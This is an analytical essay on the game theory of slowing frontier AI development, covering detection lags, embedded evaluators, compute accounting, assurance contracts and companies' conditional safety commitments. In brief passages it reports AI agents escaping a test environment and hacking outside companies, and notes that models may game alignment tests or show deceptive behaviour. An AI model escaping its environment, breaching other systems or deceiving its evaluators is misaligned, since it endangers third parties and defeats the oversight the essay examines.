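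A hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle row, which resembles a stag hunt. A leader that slows from full speed to *g* gives up profit growth of 1 and escapes a hazard of 0.9, so slowing is worthwhile only if it changes what the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case with the same effective hazard in which a leader with a small lead slows until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader loses its lead and ends up with 0.340, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing from the start. With these numbers, a trial slowdown seems to let the leader learn what its rival intends at little loss.

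In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to wait for it. Once level, they move in step. If they have overshot the safety threshold slightly, both pause until safety catches up, but if they have overshot it by too much, they race on. With the numbers above, the limit is only 0.062 above the threshold, where a pause would last about an eighth of a unit of time. Beyond that, the firms would lose too much growth by waiting, and they would still face risk during the pause because existing models stay dangerous. Firms that would have kept to a slowdown early on may therefore not keep to one later.

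Faster safety research also helps. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8. A hazard of 0.9 is then above both, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Funding alignment research could therefore achieve part of what a treaty would, though perhaps not all of it. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

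Fudenberg and Koh also examine the grim trigger. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat to race forever can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing. The threat is believable because racing is an equilibrium, but carrying it out makes an eventual disaster certain. In this version, nobody mistakes an honest firm for a cheat. Real monitoring would produce false alarms, and an agreement under which each one triggered an endless race would be more dangerous than one with milder penalties.

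### How long a cheat can stay hidden

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce the problem of monitoring.

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. The lead is permanent because both firms then move at full speed.

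With the same numbers as before, the value of cheating is:

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

The first part covers the period when the cheater's deployed models improve at full speed while the rival's still improve at the agreed pace. The 2.4 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the cheater's own progress, plus 0.5 for the rival's, plus the hazard of 0.9. The second part covers the open race that follows, including the cheater's lasting lead. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as mutual racing. It is worth 0.382 at a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 at a lag of 1. Pacing is worth 0.4, which cheating matches when e^(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, at a lag of about 0.61. Pacing therefore holds only when the lag is shorter than that.

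The time unit is arbitrary. If it were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that a firm values a dollar of next year's profit at five cents, so the 0.61 should not be read as seven months. How the limit moves is more informative. With everything else the same, the longest lag that pacing can survive is:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
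| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Quick detection matters most when the danger is moderate. When the danger is severe, a firm has little wish to race even if nobody is watching. When the hazard is below 0.5, no inspection regime can sustain joint pacing, because the firms don't want it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the detection lag is, so good monitoring makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

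Transparency could make Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race more dangerous, but it helps in a repeated one, because a firm that sees its rival break its word can still respond. Even then, more transparency isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop, and they can never restart. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard outweighs the profit from further development, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they find out very late, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they find out fairly quickly, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may go somewhat too far.

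Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until the disaster comes. If it is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, and faster detection can at first make things worse. When news is slow, a firm loses a lot by waiting to see whether its rival stops, so a fairly trusting firm stops right away. Somewhat faster news reduces that loss, and each firm waits for the other to go first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. The result depends on stopping being final, but real developers can resume, so it is a weaker guide to a temporary slowdown than to a permanent halt.

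### How people respond to a rival's risks

Retaliation supports restraint only if players respond to each other. In evolutionary game theory, an older line of research, players copy strategies that have worked well for others and need not calculate. The analysis shows which strategies spread. Han and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to study an idealised AI race, and argued that the advantage of moving first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even when it makes harm more likely.

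In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race by repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

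The experimenters found no significant difference in caution between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, although they had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Across 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead.

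Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. When selection strongly favors strategies with higher payoffs, always unsafe does best at the lowest risk level, the responsive strategy that starts unsafe does best at the middle level, and the one that starts safe does best at the highest.

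People in the experiment answered risk with risk, which fits the theory of retaliation. This finding is tentative, because the experimenters looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's recklessness endangers both. The behavior of players who fell behind suggests that any agreement that freezes the current ranking is at risk, since whoever is behind has the strongest temptation to break it.

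### What the pacing model holds fixed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms, but the real race has more. Each additional developer has to be monitored, and if one firm cheats, a grim trigger punishes all the others as well. The stopping argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops, but real firms can't observe each other instantly.

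In the model, the speed of safety progress, *g*, is constant and set from outside, but in reality it depends partly on what the developers do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show the failures that researchers now need to study, whereas current models give them plenty to study. If so, capability and safety research are linked, and the best time to slow down depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have.

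The pacing model's most important assumption is that a lead never lets one firm shut the other out, though it brings higher profits for as long as the firms survive. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, the race would have a last round, and a threat to race afterwards would deter nobody. The model therefore suits companies competing for customers over the next few years better than states that believe in a single decisive breakthrough.

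### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can shorten the lag by examining models before deployment. Amodei proposes this as the first of three steps towards a slower pace, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments worldwide. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its rivals.

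Anthropic's evaluators come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that Fudenberg and Koh name as an example of a third party that could shorten the lag. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions for things like customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture.

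These terms are much better than earlier ones. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Rivals might then not know about the withdrawal when judging whether others were still holding back. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Later, Anthropic could veto the publication of an outside review of its August risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had only the company's own report to work from.

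METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of what a deeper inspection can achieve. The project was separate from the embedded team and began before it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research itself.

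Outsiders could hardly have found this out for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment covered three unreleased models, whose training had finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had kept its old pace. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

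The dates give a rough idea of the monitoring lag. The public learned about the July model on 5 November, more than three months after its training ended. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold at the time. That judgement took almost four months to appear, even though Anthropic had invited the inspectors in. A permanent team could be faster. But the lag in the game-theoretic model ends only when the rival finds out, so an evaluator's early knowledge does little for mutual restraint until the evaluator can pass it on.

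### Secrecy and the redacted evidence

For its November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

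Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have made the risks worse.

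This is a serious argument, even though it also suits the company's commercial interests. A disclosure that speeds everyone up helps rivals monitor each other, but it also pushes the frontier further beyond the safety threshold. To retaliate, a rival needs to know only how fast the company is moving, so an evaluator could in principle avoid this problem by publishing the company's speed and keeping its methods secret. This is roughly what METR did.

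The speed of progress is hard to measure even with full access. Using benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking everything into account, it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express reports that employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If an agreement had limited companies to 1.5 times their earlier speed, METR could have said that Anthropic was probably over the limit but could not have proved it, because the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 1.3. A rival would then have to decide whether to start a race over a probable but unproven violation.

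Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A legal limit needs a measure that a company and its inspector will interpret the same way.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on those tests. Cotra wants far more evidence published first, so that rival companies can learn from one another's safety work, scientists without a stake in the industry can join in, and everyone can see which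 evaluators do their job well.

Cotra and McCandlish disagree about how much outsiders should see, and both positions have drawbacks. Cotra reports that people have tried a possible compromise, in which companies exchange evidence privately, and found it very difficult. If only conclusions are published, outsiders must rely heavily on the evaluator's independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. As long as access is voluntary, a company that dislikes the findings can decline to renew it.

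On balance, embedded evaluators are ready to detect a large secret violation, such as a hidden model far more capable than the public ones, but not yet to check compliance with a modest limit on the pace of AI development.

### Counting chips

Governments might allow inspectors to count chips even if they would never let a rival's researchers read internal messages. Training and running frontier models takes many specialised chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Compute accounting compares the work those chips could have done with the work their owner reports.

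Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips around the clock for 90 days, a total of 216 million chip-hours. If the owner's records show 150 million for serving customers and 50 million for declared experiments, an inspector would ask what happened to the other 16 million, which is enough to run the whole centre for almost a week.

This works only if the inspector knows about every data centre and can trust the records. Knowing about every data centre means tracking chips from the factory to the building, because a hidden site would be left out of the total. Trusting the records is harder, since the same chips can serve customers one day and train a model the next. An inspector could require the developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training, then rerun a short stretch and check whether the result matches the saved copy. But the inspector would have to handle the developer's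 code and data, which brings back the conflict over secrecy.

Another weakness of counting chips is that it doesn't measure how much a developer gets out of each one, even if it can show that the developer has stayed within a limit on computing power. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An inspector who tracked only training compute would have seen no change of trend that explained it.

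A limit on chips could still slow progress by reducing the number of experiments companies can run. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power or anything else would hold back Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, though it was not confident about this. A cap that matched companies' existing plans would therefore change little. If the cap were well below those plans, companies would lose a great deal by complying and so be more tempted to cheat.

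The tools for checking such a cap also need more work. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The request suggests that these employees did not think the tools were ready to use. Amodei treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step, to be attempted as far as possible while keeping in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

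### Sabotage in place of inspection

If states cannot inspect one another, they might instead threaten to sabotage or destroy one another's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang outlined this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and Fudenberg and Koh list it among proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China. As in nuclear deterrence, each side would refrain from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to carry out the threat. The proposal needs neither a treaty nor inspectors.

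Unlike retaliation by racing, successful sabotage could remove the lead that a cheater has already built, so late discovery would matter less. A rival that merely speeds up can't remove that lead, which is why a long lag before discovery is so damaging in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Sabotage could even work when one side is about to win outright, provided the attack comes in time.

The attacker still has to know when to strike. Without inspectors, it would have to rely on spies, who have less access and are more likely to be wrong. If progress comes increasingly from better research methods rather than from more machines, as at Anthropic, satellites may not be able to detect the decisive step. Destroying a building also doesn't destroy what its researchers know, or copies of a model stored elsewhere.

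Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacks on a nuclear-armed rival apply here too, because a threat deters a state only if that state believes it. If both sides believe the threat, it creates the risk of war that Katzke and Futerman warn of, and a frightened state may strike early or on bad information. The threat also gives each side a reason to hide its data centres and scatter its chips, which would slow any later inspection.

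Companies don't have this option, since they cannot lawfully wreck one another's equipment. For states, such attacks work better as a penalty for breaking an inspection agreement than as a replacement for one. Inspectors could reassure a government that a suspicious building is harmless before anyone attacks it, which spies alone would struggle to do.

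## Promises that bind only if others join

Inspectors can report whether developers are keeping a promise to slow down, but a developer that makes the promise alone may be the only one holding back. A conditional promise removes that danger because the developer commits to slowing down only if enough of its rivals do the same. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target.

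### Five developers and a threshold of four

Suppose five developers each choose between racing and holding back. Racing is worth 2 whatever the others do. Holding back is worth 3 if at least four of the five hold back, and 1 if fewer do. This game is a stag hunt and, leaving aside choices made at random, has two equilibria, one where all five hold back and one where all five race. A developer should hold back only if it thinks the odds are better than even that at least three of the other four will. If those four decide independently, that requires each to be about 61 percent likely to hold back.

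Suppose the developers can now sign a contract that commits signers to hold back if at least four sign. If fewer sign, everyone is free to race. The table gives one developer's payoff, assuming that any developer that refuses to sign races. The last contract also gives each signer a bonus of 0.5 if too few sign.

| The other four | Hold back without a contract | Sign the assurance contract | Sign the contract with a bonus | Race |
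|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three hold back or sign | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fewer than three do | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

The plain contract replaces the 1 with a 2, so signing is never worse than refusing. But it can still fail, because if nobody expects the others to sign, signing changes nothing and nobody has a reason to do it. The equilibria are now the outcomes where all five sign or at most two do.

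### A bonus for signing

The bonus removes the equilibria in which the contract fails. Tabarrok proposed it in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) and showed that it makes contributing each party's best choice whatever the others do. In the example, signing yields a payoff of 3 or 2.5 and refusing yields 2, so all five sign and the sponsor doesn't pay the bonus.

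Tabarrok gives a simpler illustration in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). Ten people each value a public good at $100, and it costs $800, or $80 each. A person who pledges gains $20 if the project goes ahead and collects the bonus if it doesn't. Tabarrok also reports a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

A sponsor has to guarantee the bonus, and the developers must believe that it would pay. With five developers, the most it could owe is 1.5, if exactly three sign. The developers can't easily fund the bonus themselves, because a signer gains nothing from getting its own money back. A government or a foundation could fund it and recover the money by charging signers a fee if the agreement succeeds. A fee of 0.3 from each of five signers would bring in 1.5 and still leave each with 2.7, more than it gets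 by racing.

The bonus has to exceed the harm a company suffers by signing, so at the scale of frontier AI it could be very large. Investors may object, for example, or rivals may learn that the company is willing to slow down. If signing lowers a company's payoff by 0.6 and the bonus is only 0.5, a signer's payoff falls from 2 to 1.9 when the contract fails, and refusing becomes the safer choice.

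The sponsor also has to know roughly what restraint is worth to each party. Suppose two of the five privately value joint restraint at 1.5 instead of 3. They refuse, only three sign, and the sponsor pays 1.5 without securing joint restraint. *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that such contracts can raise much money, mainly because it is usually hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. The small number of frontier developers makes this easier, but each has a reason to hide how much it would lose by slowing down.

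### When signers would rather cheat

The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that races while at least three others hold back gets 4 instead of 2. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever the others do. If nobody can enforce the contract, a developer does best to sign, wait for the others to hold back, and then race. A bonus doesn't help, because it rewards signing rather than keeping the promise.

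In the stag hunt, a developer that plans to race gets a payoff of 2 whether or not the others hold back, so it has no reason to mislead them by signing an agreement. The others can therefore believe a developer that signs, even if no court can enforce the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that plans to race gains when the others hold back, so it has a reason to sign anyway, and the others can't infer from a signature whether a developer will hold back.

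Enforcement fixes part of the problem. If a court enforces a contract that takes effect only when at least four of the five developers sign, four can sign and stick to it, because if any of them withdrew, the contract would fail and each would get a payoff of 2 instead of 3. But the fifth gets 4 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so the developers would compete to be the one that stays out. Requiring all five to sign prevents this free riding but gives every developer a veto. That requirement is unavoidable if one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

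### Treaties that wait for enough members

Many treaties are assurance contracts between states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, would take effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989. A minimum like this protects the first countries to ratify, but it gives the remaining countries no reason to join once the treaty is in force.

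The Montreal Protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members stopped buying ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more costly as membership grew. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty. Manufacturers also expected to find substitutes, so restraint cost them much less than it would cost a company whose whole business is frontier AI.

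The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also could not take effect until at least 55 countries had joined, including rich countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter by most counts. It had no comparable trade penalty for countries that stayed out.

For AI, who joined would matter much more than how many did. A treaty that took effect with 50 members but without the United States and China would not affect the main race. Requiring both to join before the treaty took effect would reassure each that it would not be holding back alone, but would also let either one block the treaty.

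In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that even a treaty without penalties could hold if countries know where a catastrophe begins and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. No country wants to defect if its own defection would trigger the catastrophe for everyone.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

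That argument depends on knowing where the edge is. Suppose each of the five developers can give up as many as 10 units of speed, at a cost of 1 per unit. A disaster costs each developer 20, and they avoid it if together they give up 25 units. If the other four give up 5 units each, the fifth can spend 5 to avoid a loss of 20, so it does its share. (Nobody giving up anything is also an equilibrium, since no developer can reach 25 alone, and an assurance contract would help with that.)

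Now suppose the required total could be anywhere from 0 to 50 units, with every value equally likely. This uncertainty turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each unit given up lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 to the developer that gives it up and 2 to the five together. The group does best if every developer gives up all it can, but each developer does better individually by giving up nothing, because it loses 1 for each unit it gives up and gains only 0.4.

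Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If a disaster is equally likely to do 10 or 30 units of damage, developers that decide based on the average behave as they would if the damage were certain to be 20.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran laboratory games in which groups had to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. When players knew the threshold that would trigger it, fear of crossing that threshold made collective action almost certain. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

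The theory also predicts how much uncertainty is too much. In the example with five developers, if the required total lies in a range *w* units wide, each unit a developer gives up within that range is worth 20/*w* to that developer, so giving it up is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 20 units. With a range of 20 to 30, each unit is worth 2, and there is an equilibrium in which every developer gives up 6 units and disaster is ruled out. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested groups on either side of such a dividing line and found that behavior was highly sensitive to it, as predicted.

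Uncertainty about the threshold also weakened pledges. In threshold experiments, players who know the threshold tend to propose, pledge and contribute similar amounts, while those who don't tend to pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge. An uncertain threshold still brings more cooperation than no threshold, so vague warnings of danger have some value. But these are small games with modest stakes, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size among companies or states.

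AI looks much more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, and companies have trouble locating even the thresholds they defined themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The company revised the definition in April and again in July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

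*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows that whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July was a close call. By METR's calculation, figures in the company's private risk report implied that progress had sped up 1.97-fold, against a threshold of 2, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

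Governments or companies could set their own threshold for stopping, such as a score on a particular test. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, instead proposes a treaty under which AI development would pause when government safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*). Under either approach, everyone would know when to stop. But crossing an agreed threshold doesn't itself cause a disaster, so the fear that restrains players in Barrett's model would be much weaker, and other penalties would have to replace it.

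### From if-then promises to clauses about rivals

The first safety promises by AI companies depended on what their own models could do, and little or not at all on what rivals did. In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky called these if-then commitments, meaning that a developer takes certain precautions if its model reaches a certain capability. His main example is a model that could give expert-level advice on producing weapons. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

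At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a voluntary promise of this kind. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development* names four of the best-known signatories.

Anthropic had gone further in September 2023. Its first policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

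In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

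That February, Google DeepMind had similarly written in its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do little for society unless all relevant developers take them. It also wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's version 3.0 put the conditions at the centre of its policy. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' behavior would change its own:

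- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above its research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so.
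- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and version 3.4 keeps that wording.

### Whether the clauses help or excuse racing

In its defence, Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this argument, a conditional promise that a company would keep is better than an unconditional one that it would break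 under pressure, because the latter gives its rivals false assurance.

Critics answer that Anthropic changed the terms of its commitment. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one reader argued that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional and could have stated the condition openly from the start. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, but considers it more honest to say so than to break them quietly.

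The clauses have a serious flaw as assurance contracts. In the example with five developers, a signature commits everyone at once, so nobody has to slow down before knowing that enough others will. Anthropic's second situation depends on what rivals have already achieved, not on what they have promised. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for evidence that the others were safe. The clause would be consistent with all of them being careful or none of them being careful, as in a stag hunt without a contract.

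A single company can also easily weaken these commitments. Suppose a developer has four rivals and each, independently, has an 80 percent chance of taking adequate precautions. The chance that all four do is 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, Anthropic's second commitment would not apply, and a rule like OpenAI's could let the developer loosen its requirements. Once one company does so, its rivals have a reason to follow. OpenAI's four conditions slow this process, especially the public announcement, which lets rivals and critics dispute the company's reasons.

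Each company also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. The November announcement shows the difficulty. Even if Anthropic soon has a model above its research threshold, the first commitment requires a delay only if no competitor is close behind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Anthropic would struggle to show that a company with such a model was far behind.

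As they stand, the clauses explain why a company won't hold back alone more than they help several hold back together. They do remove one obstacle, because a rival can now read what Anthropic would do in return for better safety, and outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give that rival something to check. The first clause might even restrain a company that is far ahead, which no assurance contract could do if the others refused to sign.

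Promises about a company's own models have also had some effect. OpenAI's framework obliged it to give Astra stronger safeguards once the model reached the "Critical" level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In July, its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). So a company will sometimes stop alone, at least briefly, just after its own systems fail.

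*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, casts more doubt on such promises. It describes a hypothetical promise, written in 2020, to pause if AI ever showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, and argues that models have since done this or come close. A threshold that seems alarming beforehand can look ordinary by the time a company reaches it, which is a good reason to fix the trigger and the response in advance.

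### Offers to pause together

Several heads of AI companies have said that they would hold back if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis tentatively said he would, and added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI approached (New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026)). In June, Anthropic made a more formal offer in *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that if developers at or near the frontier paused in a way that others could verify, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

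*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. The essay also says that a credible pause needs a trigger, a rule for ending it and someone to adjudicate. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that Anthropic supplied none of the three. An expectation is also weaker than a promise. In November, Amodei was less favorable to a pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted to slow it down and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

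Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. Altman called it a great idea and said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Going first worked here partly because admitting evaluators doesn't give up a lead, whereas slowing down might.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The pause could be voluntary, based on an agreement among developers, or coordinated through a single auditor. Because rivals also stop, a developer that reports a dangerous result falls less far behind. But each company then has a financial interest in its rivals passing their tests,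 so it may prefer easier tests.

A full stop is also a lot to ask of a signatory that isn't sure the others will stop too. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that developers agree on a minimum interval between frontier releases and lengthen it a little at a time. Each step requires little of any developer, and developers can shorten the interval if one defects. But a limit on releases would not stop a developer from racing internally.

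In December 2026, OpenAI proposed common rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before they push AI past successive thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, while under shared rules each developer would know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open the exact threshold and how to pass it.

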